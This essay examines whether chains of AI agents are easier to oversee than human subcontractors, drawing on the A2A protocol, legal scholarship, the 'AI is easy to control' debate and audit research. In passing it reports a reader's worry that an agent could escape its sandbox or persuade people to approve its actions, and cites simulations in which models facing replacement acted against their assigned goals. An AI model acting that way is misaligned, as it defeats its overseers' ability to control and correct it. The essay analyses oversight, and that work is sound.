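# Are chains of AI agents easier to oversee than human outsourcing?

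## Agent chains, human subcontracting and what oversight requires

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can plan, use tools and act over many steps. One agent can hand part of its task to another, which can do the same, much as a contractor passes work to a subcontractor. The organisation at the head of the chain usually has to answer for the result, whoever produced it. Companies have long been in that position with human contractors, and some people now argue that agents are easier to oversee. How far that is true depends on who runs each agent and how much each operator lets the others see.

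### What an agent is

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes the two pieces of software that turn a model into an agent, the scaffold and the harness. The scaffold connects the model to particular tools, memory and services. The harness runs the model in a loop. When the model's output names an action, such as opening a file or querying a database, the harness carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next step. The harness can also stop at set points and wait for a person's approval.

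Reid and colleagues do not count a system as an agent unless it has the loop. A program that puts every form through the same fixed prompt is a workflow on this definition, even if it uses a very strong model. The distinction matters for oversight because the designer of a workflow knows in advance which steps will happen. An agent's steps depend on what it found in earlier ones, so two similar files can take different routes, and one may be passed to another agent.

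A delegation chain forms when one party passes a task to a second, which passes it to a third. Each pass is a hop. The client is the organisation that wants the work done and must answer for it. Hops inside a single company can be quite simple. Reid and colleagues mention coding products in which a main agent starts several worker agents on parts of a job, and customer-service systems in which a router agent sends a query to a specialist agent with all the original context. The same organisation controls both ends of these hops and can arrange them as it likes, but a hop to another company's agent needs an agreed format.

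### How work crosses from one company's agent to another's

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for this kind of handoff. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. Its maintainers froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers. The guide reduces the protocol to four objects: the agent card, the message, the task and the artifact.

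A handoff begins with the agent card, a small file that the company offering an agent publishes at a fixed address on its website. The card gives the agent's name, a description, a list of skills, the address for requests and the way to log in. The client's software reads the card and sends a message, which can contain text, files or structured data. The remote agent normally replies by opening a task, to which it assigns an identifying number and a state that changes as the work goes on. The task can be submitted, working, completed, failed, rejected or, if the client requests it in time, cancelled. It can also pause because the remote agent needs more information or another credential for some other system. The task's output is called an artifact, and can be a document, an image or a table of data. Ghumare notes that the remote agent may answer a request that takes little work with a single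 message instead of opening a task. The client then has no task number to refer to.

The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* deliberately does not cover how the remote agent gets from message to artifact. One of its guiding principles is "opaque execution", which means that agents work together based on the skills they declare and the information they exchange, "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". This wording is from version 0.2.1, an early text, but Ghumare describes version 1.0 as resting on the same assumption that the client does not get the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

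There are sensible reasons for this opacity. A vendor may not want to share its prompts with every customer. Opacity also protects the client, since a client with medical records in its own agent's memory does not expose them by asking another agent for help. The A2A Project's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* adds that opacity fits the ordinary security model, in which a client and a server keep their internals separate.

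By default, a client learns little from the card. pkg.go.dev's *a2a* (2026), the reference page for the project's own Go library, lists the card's current fields. The field for the provider, meaning the organisation behind the agent, is optional, and the agent's version number can be in any format the provider likes. A provider can sign the card cryptographically, which helps a client detect a forged or altered card but not check whether the description is accurate. No field names the underlying model or other companies whose agents may do part of the work. The protocol allows extensions and free-form metadata, so a provider could disclose these things but doesn't have to.

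Suppose the remote agent passes part of the task to a third agent. If it uses A2A, it opens a second exchange with that agent, and this exchange has its own card and task number. The basic protocol does not report the second exchange to the first client, whose task stays in the state "working".

Companies do not yet seem to build chains like this often. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that firms had plenty of agents but rarely connected them by design. They consulted a selection of industry representatives and call their finding a snapshot, so it is thin evidence about the whole economy. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* suggests wider adoption, but it is a press release from a body that was promoting the standard, and a count of adopting organisations does not show how much live work passes between them. The supply of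 agents is further along, and Reid and colleagues describe a market of firms that sell agents as a service to clients who need no expertise of their own.

### An insurance claim on its way down a chain

An imaginary insurer runs its own claims agent, which receives a customer's file containing a form, some photographs, a repair invoice and a handwritten letter. The claims agent sends the file to a vendor's document agent, which extracts the policy number, the date of the incident and the amount. Reid and colleagues found that companies were already developing agents to turn submitted documents into structured information.

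The vendor's agent reads print well but struggles with handwriting, so it passes handwritten pages to another agent, which belongs to a company the insurer has never heard of. That agent misreads the date in the letter as 3 March instead of 8 March. The policy began on 5 March. The wrong date is passed back up the chain, and the insurer's claims agent concludes that the accident happened before the cover started. The insurer refuses the claim, and the customer complains.

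The insurer's own records contain the file it sent, a task number, the states "working" and "completed", and an artifact that looks fine but has a wrong date in it. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents exchange structured fields instead of free text. Fixed fields would have caught a missing date, but not this error, because 3 March is a valid date. They use the term "cascading reliability failure" for an error that one agent passes on and the next accepts as good input. They cite a study by Barrak of a chain with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which the downstream agents corrected only a small fraction of upstream errors.

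Suppose people do the same work instead. The insurer hires a claims-processing firm, whose clerks type up the files. In busy weeks the firm sends the handwritten ones to a subcontractor without telling the insurer, and a typist there reads an 8 as a 3. The insurer gets back the same wrong date, and the two cases look almost identical to it.

Reid and colleagues think much of what organisations know about managing people also applies to agents: giving each role only the permissions it needs, never letting one party both initiate and approve an important action, keeping audit trails, and checking suppliers before using them. They also list differences. Agents work faster than a person can step in. Many copies of an agent can run from one specification at once, so a flaw in it appears in all of them, whereas two tired typists misread different dates. And the threat of dismissal, which may make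 a typist check her work, does not motivate an agent.

### Oversight as five abilities

Reid and colleagues define oversight as keeping agents' activity visible enough that the people responsible can interpret it and intervene. They treat attribution, the tracing of an outcome to the agents and people who caused it, as a separate practice, and ask in addition that somebody be answerable for every agent. A comparison with human contractors needs all of this together, plus one thing more, the ability to experiment. Oversight then comes to five abilities, which the insurer would want to use as follows:

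1. **To see what each party did.** Which agents or people handled the file, what did each receive, and what did each pass on? At this stage the insurer wants to find the hop at which 8 became 3.
2. **To find out why.** A bad scan, an instruction to guess when unsure and a general weakness with handwriting would all give the same wrong date, and they call for different repairs.
3. **To test what would have happened otherwise.** If the insurer could put the same letter through again with a cleaner scan, or with a different reader, it could check its explanation instead of trusting it. It could also estimate how many earlier refusals rest on the same mistake.
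4. **To stop it.** The insurer wants no more letters to go to that reader, and it may want back the copies of customers' letters that are already there.
5. **To hold someone answerable.** Somebody has to correct the decision, pay for the damage and have a reason to prevent the next one. An agent can't do any of these in its own right, so this ability always has to reach a person or a company.

An overseer can have one of these abilities without the others. The insurer can stop using the vendor and never learn who misread the letter. A perfect log could show that the date changed at the second hop without showing why. A contract could make the vendor pay for every wrong refusal even if nobody, including the vendor, could explain any of them. Anyone who claims that agents are "easier to oversee" therefore needs to say which ability they mean.

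### Four arrangements, and who controls what

Anyone making the claim also needs to specify who runs the agent's model and who runs the software around it, because these arrangements vary. Four cases matter to the insurer.

- **(a) Model and software in-house.** The insurer runs everything on systems whose records, settings and permissions it controls. It holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produced and that determine how the model responds.
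- **(b) A rented model inside the insurer's own software.** The harness, prompts and tools belong to the insurer, but at each step its software sends text to an AI company and gets text back. The insurer can record all of that traffic. It cannot look inside the model, and the AI company decides when to change or retire it.
- **(c) A vendor agent under contract.** Another company runs both model and software. The insurer can instruct the agent but does not operate it. If the vendor shows only requests, status and results, and keeps back its model, prompts, tools, reasoning and suppliers, it is an opaque vendor. An A2A connection gives the insurer about this much unless the contract adds to it.
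- **(d) An unknown agent behind that vendor.** The insurer has no contract with whoever runs it, has never seen its card, and may not know that it exists.

In the insurer's chain, the claims agent falls under (a) or (b), the document agent under (c) and the handwriting reader under (d).

Reid and colleagues instead sort deployments into three tiers, according to the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can impose whatever controls it chooses. Under federated governance, several organisations each govern their own agents but accept shared rules and use shared infrastructure. In open environments, there is no central authority, and distrust is the sensible default between strangers. Their main point is that the tier determines which controls are available and who can apply them.

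Arrangements (a) and (b) both belong to the singular tier. According to a footnote in the study, when an AI vendor runs the model, the client and the vendor jointly deploy one agent rather than linking two. That is reasonable if the question is who has authority over the system, since the insurer still sets a rented model's objectives and permissions. But the insurer can look inside only a model it holds, not one it rents, so any advantage that depends on looking inside the model may exist in (a) but not in (b), even though both are in the same tier.

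The footnote also covers agents that a vendor runs on the client's behalf, where the border with (c) is unclear. An agent that the insurer specifies itself on a supplier's platform stays in the singular tier. The document agent does not, because the vendor decides what it is told, which tools it has and where it sends difficult pages. Arrangement (c) comes close to federated governance if the contract has good terms on records and permissions, but an ordinary service contract without them falls well short.

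A client can also end up in (c) by accident. Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters a tier through its own deployment decisions. In slight tension with this, they also caution that if a supplier starts to use an agent at its end, the system now includes an agent that the client does not govern. The human claims-processing firm could start using an agent next month, and the insurer would have a vendor agent in its chain without having made any decision.

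Arrangement (d) is the hardest to place, because the tiers describe pairs of agents that interact, and the insurer's agent never interacts with the handwriting reader. The vendor and the reader's owner may well have a thorough contract, in which case that link could count as federated, but the insurer is not a party to it. In relation to the reader, the insurer is in much the same position as in an open environment, with no rules in common and nothing it can check. It does still have a contract with the vendor, though, and can try to reach the reader through that.

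## The argument that agents are easier to oversee than people

The case for agents starts with the fact that they are software. The harness handles all of the model's inputs and outputs, so it can keep a record and stop or restart the run without relying on the agent's honesty or memory. An employer who wants to know what a typist did last March has to rely at least partly on the typist.

Written out in full, the argument has seven premises. The seventh is easy to leave out.

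1. Someone can record everything an agent receives, produces, does with its tools and hands on. The ordered record of a task is its trace.
2. Someone can run the recorded work again from the same starting state, or run it again with one thing changed.
3. Someone can look inside the agent's model, at its weights and at the activity that leads to an output.
4. Someone can halt the agent at once and revoke its permissions.
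5. Agents have no pay, career or business of their own, so they have no private interests to collude over.
6. Human subcontractors lack these advantages, or have them only in a much weaker form.
7. The party that has to oversee the chain is the one that holds the advantages in premises 1 to 4.

The conclusion is that this party can oversee a chain of agents more easily than a chain of human subcontractors.

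If the first four premises are true, an overseer can see what happened, explain it, test the explanation and stop the agent. Premise 5, if true, means only that there is less misconduct to look for. None of the premises helps to hold anyone accountable, so even if the argument is sound, it doesn't settle who corrects the refusal and pays for it.

In the first four premises, "someone" could be a different party for each agent. In many chains, every agent has an operator who can oversee it (∀a∃p), but it doesn't follow that a single party can oversee every agent (∃p∀a). The second claim is much stronger, and the client needs a still stronger one, that the client itself can oversee every agent.

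Each of the three operators in the insurer's chain could keep a perfect trace of its own agent. The company behind the handwriting reader could find the misread date, run the page again and switch the reader off within minutes. The insurer could do none of this, just as it never sees whatever logs the human claims-processing firm keeps of its typists' work. Premise 7 is needed to get from "someone can oversee this chain" to "the client can oversee this chain". The premise can be true of one advantage and false of another. For example, a client that rents a model can log its traffic but can't inspect its weights.

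### Questioning an algorithm about a decision

An influential version of the argument comes from discrimination law and predates today's AI agents. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues claimed that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm makes the decision than when a person does.

Suppose a firm hires fewer women than men for a sales job, and a court has to decide why. The hiring manager may lie, or may not know, since people often choose for reasons they are unaware of and make up an explanation afterwards. If the firm used an algorithm, an investigator has more evidence to examine. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish two programs that people often confuse. The "trainer" uses past data and an objective, such as predicted sales revenue, to produce the "screener", which scores each applicant. An investigator can change a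 single feature in an applicant's file, run the screener again and see whether the score changes. The investigator can also check which data the trainer had and which objective its designers chose.

These checks help locate the source of the gap. The screening rule might use gender directly, the objective might put women at a disadvantage, the inputs might be poor, or the screener might predict badly. The gap might also reflect differences between the groups that arose long before anyone applied. With a human manager, all of these possibilities are mixed together in one person's judgement.

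Kleinberg and colleagues rest their case on records and reruns (premises 1 and 2), so it doesn't require anyone to understand the screener's code. They concede that people can't tell what an algorithm will do by reading it and have to run it to find out. They also make a careful version of premise 5. The algorithm has no ulterior motives, they write, but the people who choose its data and objective may have some, so regulating algorithms largely means regulating those people.

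They say this holds only if the law requires firms to store every component of the algorithm, including the training data, and to open it to examination and experiment. Without such safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. This requirement is premise 7, stated as a demand on lawmakers. A court can order a defendant to hand over its records, but the insurer can't force the company behind the handwriting reader to do so without going to court.

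This reasoning also applies to agents, but less well. A screener turns one set of features into one score, so changing a feature shows what that feature does. An agent works in steps, and a small change at the first step can alter the later ones. The agent may also query a database that someone has updated since the previous run. The experiment is still possible, and far better than any we could run on a typist, but its result is harder to interpret.

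### The same claim about language models

*Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, a 2026 Stanford Law Review essay by Kim and Eisler, extends the claim to present-day AI. It concerns disparate impact, the American doctrine under which a practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without justification, regardless of intent. Kim and Eisler argue that this doctrine suits algorithms better than the people it was written for, because algorithms have three useful properties. An algorithm applies the same criteria to every input (consistency), investigators can reproduce its outputs under controlled conditions (replicability), and it is one fixed process, whereas a person's decisions mix stated criteria with mood, bias and office culture (flatness).

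In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, the plaintiffs failed because they couldn't show that thousands of managers had exercised their discretion in a common way. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court described an AI system that screened job applicants as a "unified policy" and gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action. The Workday plaintiffs could therefore test one system instead of thousands of separate judgements.

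Language models complicate this argument because the same input can produce different outputs. Kim and Eisler reply that the outputs come from a fixed distribution, so the pattern over many answers is stable even though single answers vary. They cite a study in which language models scored about 361,000 résumés and showed consistent racial and gender disparities. Elsewhere in the essay, they call the outputs of algorithms deterministic, which doesn't fit their account of language models.

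The weaker claim is enough for studying disparate impact, which is about patterns, but it helps less with a single letter. If the insurer had the page read again and got 8 March, it would know that the reader can get the date right, but not why the reader got it wrong the first time. The distribution also stays fixed only until someone changes the model, which a vendor can do between runs.

The second half of the essay is about why plaintiffs haven't won many lawsuits over algorithms if algorithms are so easy to test. Applicants often don't know that an algorithm handled their application, let alone which one led to their rejection in a sequence of intake screening, résumé parsing and final scoring. Those who do know see only their own result and have no figures for other applicants. Kim and Eisler concede that people who challenge human decision makers face the same two barriers. This matters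 for the comparison with subcontractors because, on their account, outsiders are no worse off with an algorithm but don't benefit from its being testable either.

They propose three remedies: audit rights for regulators, compulsory reporting of outcomes by group, and legal standing for testers who submit applications from invented people. A client could copy the third, which needs no access to the inside of the system. The insurer could mix handwritten letters with known dates into the files it sends and count how many dates come back wrong. It would learn roughly how often the chain misreads handwriting, but not at which step.

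### What "white box" means

A second argument comes from a dispute about whether people could lose control of very capable AI. In their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose claimed that even AI more capable than people will remain "much more controllable than humans for the foreseeable future".

Pope and Belrose argue that developers have more control over an AI system than parents and societies have over a child. Parents and societies shape children with role models, rewards and punishments, which Pope and Belrose describe as poking at the brain's learning algorithms from the outside. This works fairly well but sometimes produces the opposite of what the parents wanted. Developers, they say, control everything an AI system takes in and can alter its weights directly by gradient descent, a method that changes each weight slightly in whichever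 direction improves the output. Developers can also run many experiments and reset the system's memory before each one, so it can't adapt to the experimenters. Pope and Belrose sum up the contrast by calling AIs "white boxes" and human brains "black boxes".

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, objected that the label mixes up two different facts. The first is that anyone who trains a language model can view every weight and internal activation and change the weights, which nobody can do with a mouse's brain or a person's. The second is that this access doesn't explain much by itself. A satisfying explanation of why a model reliably outputs "apple" instead of "banana" might take decades of work, whereas an aircraft's designers can probably explain quite soon why it tends to pitch left in thin air. Byrnes thought both sides should accept both facts and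 stop using the two terms. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, another response to the essay, likewise describes a "huge gap" between having the weights and understanding what goes on in them.

Belrose answered in a comment under Byrnes's reply that the argument rests on the ability to change a system by optimising its weights directly. She thought that even developers who could only write prompts would be better placed than people managing people, because they can run controlled experiments. She also listed ways to intervene while an AI is working, such as cutting its reasoning short, making it explain itself in human language or rolling it back to an earlier state.

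This answer defends the claim about control, but not premise 3 as an overseer would use it. The insurer wants to find out why the reader misread a date, and being able to retrain a model is of limited use for that. Opinions differed on how long it would take to understand models. Under the same reply, Kaj Sotala guessed that researchers would have a fairly rigorous toolkit in less than a decade. Some of the evidence on what inspection can explain today is much newer than this exchange.

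Byrnes and Belrose disagreed on a narrower point about reruns. Byrnes pointed out that resetting a system works for models whose weights stay fixed while they run. A system that keeps learning changes slightly with every task, as a person does, so an earlier experiment may no longer apply to it. Belrose replied that experimenters could include the learning in the experiment. An agent that keeps notes between tasks raises a mild form of the same problem even if its weights never change, because repeating a run also requires restoring the notes.

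Some critics accepted much of the comparison. Sam Marks, in another comment on the same page, agreed that developers have white-box access, better control over training and rewards, and better conditions for research than anyone has with people. But he worried about what happens after release, when very capable systems deal with the outside world and with other AI systems in ways that are hard to monitor. Pope and Belrose say that "we" can do all these things, but "we" means whoever trains and runs the model, which excludes a company that buys work from somebody else's agent.

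### A separate copy for every task

The journalist Timothy B. Lee put the case in more practical terms in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (Understanding AI, 2025). He had been testing Claude Code, a coding agent that runs commands on the user's computer. It asked him for permission before doing anything risky, but this didn't work very well. He often couldn't tell what a command was for, and he soon gave blanket permission for many of the common ones.

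He had more confidence in limits on what the agent could reach. Claude Code had access only to the files in its working directory. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules ran each instance in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer closed off from everything else. Organisations try to restrict people in a similar way, following a principle called least privilege, but they can't be very strict because an employee does many different things in a week and nobody can predict which files she will need. A user can start a fresh copy of an agent for each task and give it only what that task requires. If the result is bad, the user can delete the copy and try again with a different prompt.

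The premises about records and stopping don't cover access. An agent that can't reach much needs less watching. The copy of the insurer's claims agent that handles one customer's file doesn't need to open any other customer's, whereas a clerk's login usually opens many.

A sandbox wouldn't prevent the misread date, though, because the reader was supposed to have the letter. To catch mistakes in the work itself, Lee relies on review before anything takes effect. Programmers have automated tests, experienced colleagues who read each change, releases that start with one per cent of users, and version control to undo bad changes. He thinks other fields have equivalents, such as reviewing blueprints before building a factory, but he admits that software's procedures are unusually rigorous. An insurer that processes thousands of small claims may have no one who rereads the letters.

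A reader objected in a comment under the article that a sandbox works only if the agent can't hack its way out, and human approval works only if the agent can't talk people into approving. Lee had written that he doesn't really believe in superintelligence, but the objection doesn't require it, since an agent could be very good at hacking and ordinary at everything else. The strength of Lee's case therefore depends on how capable the agent is, and he was writing about the coding agents of 2025.

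His examples also differ from chains because the user or the maker of the product sets the limits in each one. The insurer can black out everything on a page except the paragraph it wants read, but it can't decide where the vendor's document agent sends the page next.

### What people have and agents lack

A fair comparison also has to include what people have that agents lack, which the seven premises leave out. The critics' argument is strongest on this point.

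Economists study delegation as the principal-agent problem. A principal gives work to an agent, meaning anyone who acts for somebody else. The agent knows things about the work that the principal doesn't, and may want different things. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies this theory and the common law of agency to AI. Its example is a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction leaves open how often the agent has to report, which methods are off limits and whether it may pass some of the work to other agents. The user wants the agent to settle most of this without asking, so delegating the task means knowing less than the agent about how it is done.

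Kolt argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not be effective on agents that work at great speed and scale and whose decisions nobody can interpret. He argues cautiously, from legal and economic theory, but he exposes a weakness in premise 1, which is that a trace can be complete without anyone having read it. If an agent handles ten thousand claims a day, working out which ones went wrong is much harder than recording them.

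Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) find the same gap between AI agents in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. When a supervising agent assigns subtasks, each sub-agent works from its own context window, the limited amount of text its model can take in at once. The supervisor doesn't see that text, and the sub-agent's weights are very hard to interpret. The supervisor may not see the sub-agent's reasoning either, or may see only an explanation written afterward.

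The point about context windows is not very troubling when one organisation runs everything, because the surrounding software can save the text for people to read even if the supervising agent never sees it. Rauba and colleagues accept that a principal can obtain outputs of this kind, and base their argument mainly on the effort of checking them. But when the sub-agent belongs to another company, the organisation cannot get the text.

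A well-known way to manage people whose work can't be watched is to pay them for results. Rauba and colleagues illustrate this with a gold mine. A miner who works hard has a two-in-three chance of a find worth $2,000, and one who takes it easy has a one-in-three chance. Otherwise the mine yields $500. Under a fixed wage, the miner has no reason to work hard, and the owner can expect $1,000. If the owner instead pays a $100 bonus for a large find and nothing otherwise, the miner has a reason to work hard, and the owner's expected profit rises to about $1,433, even though the owner still can't see how hard the miner works.

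A client who can't watch a subcontractor can still withhold payment, take its business elsewhere or sue, which gives people a reason to check their own work. These threats don't deter an agent. Reid and colleagues' observation about dismissal also applies to liability, because an agent has no money to pay damages and no licence to lose. Whoever trains the model can reward and penalise its outputs during training, but that is more like altering a worker than paying one, and a client using a vendor's agent can't do it.

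Under premise 5, an agent has no interests of its own, so it has no reason to cheat, but a client also has nothing to threaten it with. Rauba and colleagues doubt the premise. They cite simulations in which models that faced replacement acted against the goals set for them, and for that reason they want designers to use the economists' tools on agents. If they are right, incentives might work on agents to some extent, but an advocate of agents could not then easily claim that agents have nothing to collude over.

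Deterrents still work on the companies. If the insurer pays its vendor by accuracy, the vendor has a reason to test the handwriting reader or find a better one. The insurer can also pay by accuracy in the human chain, where each typist has a job to lose as well.

People also have the advantage of variety. Copies of one agent share its flaws, a drawback of what Kim and Eisler call consistency. Suppose two typists each misread one date in fifty. If they read every letter independently and their mistakes are unrelated, both will get the same letter wrong about once in 2,500. If the readers are instead two copies of one agent, they will tend to misread the same letters, so the second reading may catch very little. The insurer would do better with a second reader built on a different model, but an opaque vendor doesn't say which model it uses, so the insurer can't tell whether the second reader's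 model is different.

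## How well oversight of human subcontractors works

Premise 6 is that a client can do much less to record, repeat, inspect or halt the work of human subcontractors than that of AI agents. This sounds plausible, and researchers have measured parts of it in practice. The evidence comes from clothing factories, pollution audits in India and the files of fraud investigators. It doesn't cover insurers' typists, but in every case an organisation, like the insurer, relies on work it can't watch.

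### Orders that end up in another factory

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,129 people. The major brands whose goods were made there said they had not placed orders with any of the building's factories. A few months earlier, a fire at the Tazreen Fashion factory near Dhaka had killed more than 100 workers. Some of the clothes there were for a large American retailer, whose order had gone to a different, authorised factory.

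Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Can Brands Claim Ignorance?*, studied how often suppliers pass orders on like this and whether a buyer could predict it. Their data came from a middleman in Asia that places buyers' orders with factories and supervises production. The middleman keeps a list of factories that have passed a building inspection. A supplier may give an order to another factory but should tell the buyer through the middleman. Suppliers told the buyer only when the other factory was on the list.

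The middleman's staff also check every order for quality during production. If a supplier has sent the order elsewhere, the supplier tells the staff where, and they check it there. After Rana Plaza, one of the middleman's lines of business began recording when this happened. It didn't tell the suppliers it was keeping count or penalise them.

The records cover 32,477 orders that 226 factories delivered to 30 buyers between October 2013 and May 2014. The orders were mostly mass-market clothes for lesser-known North American brands. The factories had sent 36.4% of the orders to unlisted factories without permission. Of the 226 factories, 128 never did this, 26 did it with every order, and the other 72 did it with about half of their orders.

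The middleman's staff checked the clothes in the unlisted factories, so someone one step away from the buyer knew where each order was. The buyer didn't know, and before Rana Plaza the middleman kept no record of it. Suppliers may have been frank with the inspectors because nothing depended on their answers. Caro and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Plambeck and Taylor in which more auditing can backfire, because a supplier that can hide its subcontracting puts its effort into hiding it. If the model is right, a buyer that began using these records to punish suppliers might soon find them less reliable.

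The best predictor of unauthorised subcontracting was whether the factory had subcontracted its previous order. If it had, the next order was about 31 percentage points more likely to be subcontracted too. Caro and colleagues suggest that a factory with too much work during one order usually still has too much during the next, though a factory might also decide once for a batch of similar orders. The insurer's claims-processing firm, which sends out handwritten files in busy weeks, would fit the first explanation.

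When a buyer paid 25% less than the factory's usual price for that type of garment, the probability of subcontracting also rose by at least 3.3 percentage points. It was about eight points lower for a well-known brand. Surprisingly, orders with long lead times were subcontracted more often than those with tight deadlines, perhaps because they tend to be for basic garments that small informal factories can sew.

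Caro and colleagues then fitted a simple statistical model to the earlier orders and used it to predict the later ones. When the model included each factory's own record, it classified more than 82% of orders correctly. Without that record it got between 51% and 67% right, only slightly better than assuming that no supplier ever subcontracts. A buyer can therefore predict much of the subcontracting it can't see, but only if somebody has recorded the supplier's past behaviour. The results come from a single middleman, and Caro and colleagues decline to generalise to the whole industry. The data also don't show who the unlisted factories were or whether conditions in them were bad.

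### What supplier audits miss

A buyer who can't watch a factory can send an auditor. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, which one large auditing company carried out between 2004 and 2009. The auditors' checklist covered child labour, working hours, minimum wages and safety, with items as specific as blocked exits and missing first-aid supplies. Every factory in the sample had at least two audits, so Short and colleagues could compare audits of the same factory.

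Auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. They also recorded fewer when someone on the team had audited that factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when it consisted only of men. Auditors whom Short and colleagues interviewed explained the last result by saying that most workers in these factories are women, most managers are men, and the women talk more openly to female auditors.

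The study's weakness is that it counts recorded violations and has no independent measure of factory conditions. A returning auditor might find fewer violations because the factory has improved, although the analysis controls for how many audits a factory has already had. Differences in factory conditions less easily explain the effect of who pays for the audit because, according to the interviews, buyers usually decided who would pay and didn't base the decision on a factory's violation rate.

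An audit can also miss the violations it is meant to catch. In 2012 auditors certified a factory in Pakistan under SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions. A few weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of people. Locked emergency exits and barred windows, which the standard forbids, trapped some of them.

### An experiment on who pays the auditor

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) had the independent measure that the factory study lacked. It describes a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an Indian state that has required yearly environmental audits from its dirtier industrial plants since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

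The rules were strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at the textile plants that made up most of the sample. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements.

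The experiment covered 473 plants. Duflo and colleagues picked about half of them at random for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
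- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Near the end, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of plants still under the old system, without telling the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particulate matter, which is fine particles from the plants' boilers, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, and the colleges found 19% there. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

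The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at plants under the new one, so the improvement can't be explained by more honest firms signing up.

Plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes hardest. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely high readings at plants under the old system, and capping these reduces it to 0.14 or 0.11.

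Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the pay mattered, but the comparison between years was not randomized.

The result is encouraging for human oversight, but it also shows how much work oversight takes. Under the old system, the auditor and the plant both gained from a false report, which economists study as collusion between supervisor and supervised. Ending this collusion required taking the choice of auditor away from the plant, paying the full cost of the work and repeating a fifth of it. If the insurer's claims-processing firm hired its own quality checker, the insurer would be relying on something like the old system.

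### How frauds come to light

Overseers often learn about problems from other people rather than from their own checks. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly collects cases that its members have worked on. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 frauds that people committed against the organisations they worked for, in 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of them, internal audits 15% and reviews by management 13%. Employees gave 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%.

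Tips matter so much partly because fraudsters can tamper with records. They created false paper documents in 39% of the cases and false electronic ones in 28%. Only 11% of the frauds involved no concealment. A warehouse worker who knows that a delivery never arrived can tell that the invoice for it is false, even if it looks perfect.

Organisations with a hotline or another formal way to report fraud lost a median of $100,000 per case, and the fraud had run for a median of 11 months. For those without one, the figures were $150,000 and 17 months. Hotlines may not explain the whole difference, since an organisation that sets one up probably has other good controls too.

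The 43% is a share of frauds that somebody found and an ACFE member investigated. We don't know how many frauds nobody reported, so we can't say how likely a tip is when a fraud occurs. The cases also involve people cheating their own employer, whereas the client doesn't employ a subcontractor's staff, who may not even know who the client is. According to ACFE, whistleblowers who don't use a formal channel most often tell their direct supervisor, and in a chain the supervisor may be the person who sent the work out.

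Tips also work better for wrongdoing than for honest mistakes. A typist who misreads an 8 as a 3 doesn't know she has done it, and the typist next to her has nothing to report. The insurer found out because a customer lost money and complained. If the same mistake had led the insurer to pay a claim it should have refused, the customer would have had no reason to call.

### Reputation, careers, duty and time

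Besides the chance of a colleague reporting them, people have other reasons to do honest work, such as protecting their reputation. The lower rate of unauthorised subcontracting for well-known brands fits this, since a scandal involving a famous brand can also hurt its supplier. But the kind of reputation that wins work depends on what the person hiring wants. Duflo and colleagues point out that in Gujarat an auditor could profit from being known as lenient, because the plants chose their own auditors.

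A clean record is also a poor guide to whether someone will commit fraud. In the ACFE data, 88% of fraudsters passed their background checks without a warning sign, according to ASIS International's *Fraud Prevention Background Checks* (2026). That figure excludes applicants who were rejected because of a check, so it doesn't show that the checks are useless.

Employees who commit fraud put their careers at risk. Employers dismissed roughly seven in ten of the fraudsters in the ACFE cases. The threat of dismissal hadn't stopped these people, but the cases don't include those it did stop. Losses were larger when the fraudster had worked there longer, with a median of $50,000 for less than a year and $200,000 for more than ten years. Long-serving staff probably have more access and know the controls better.

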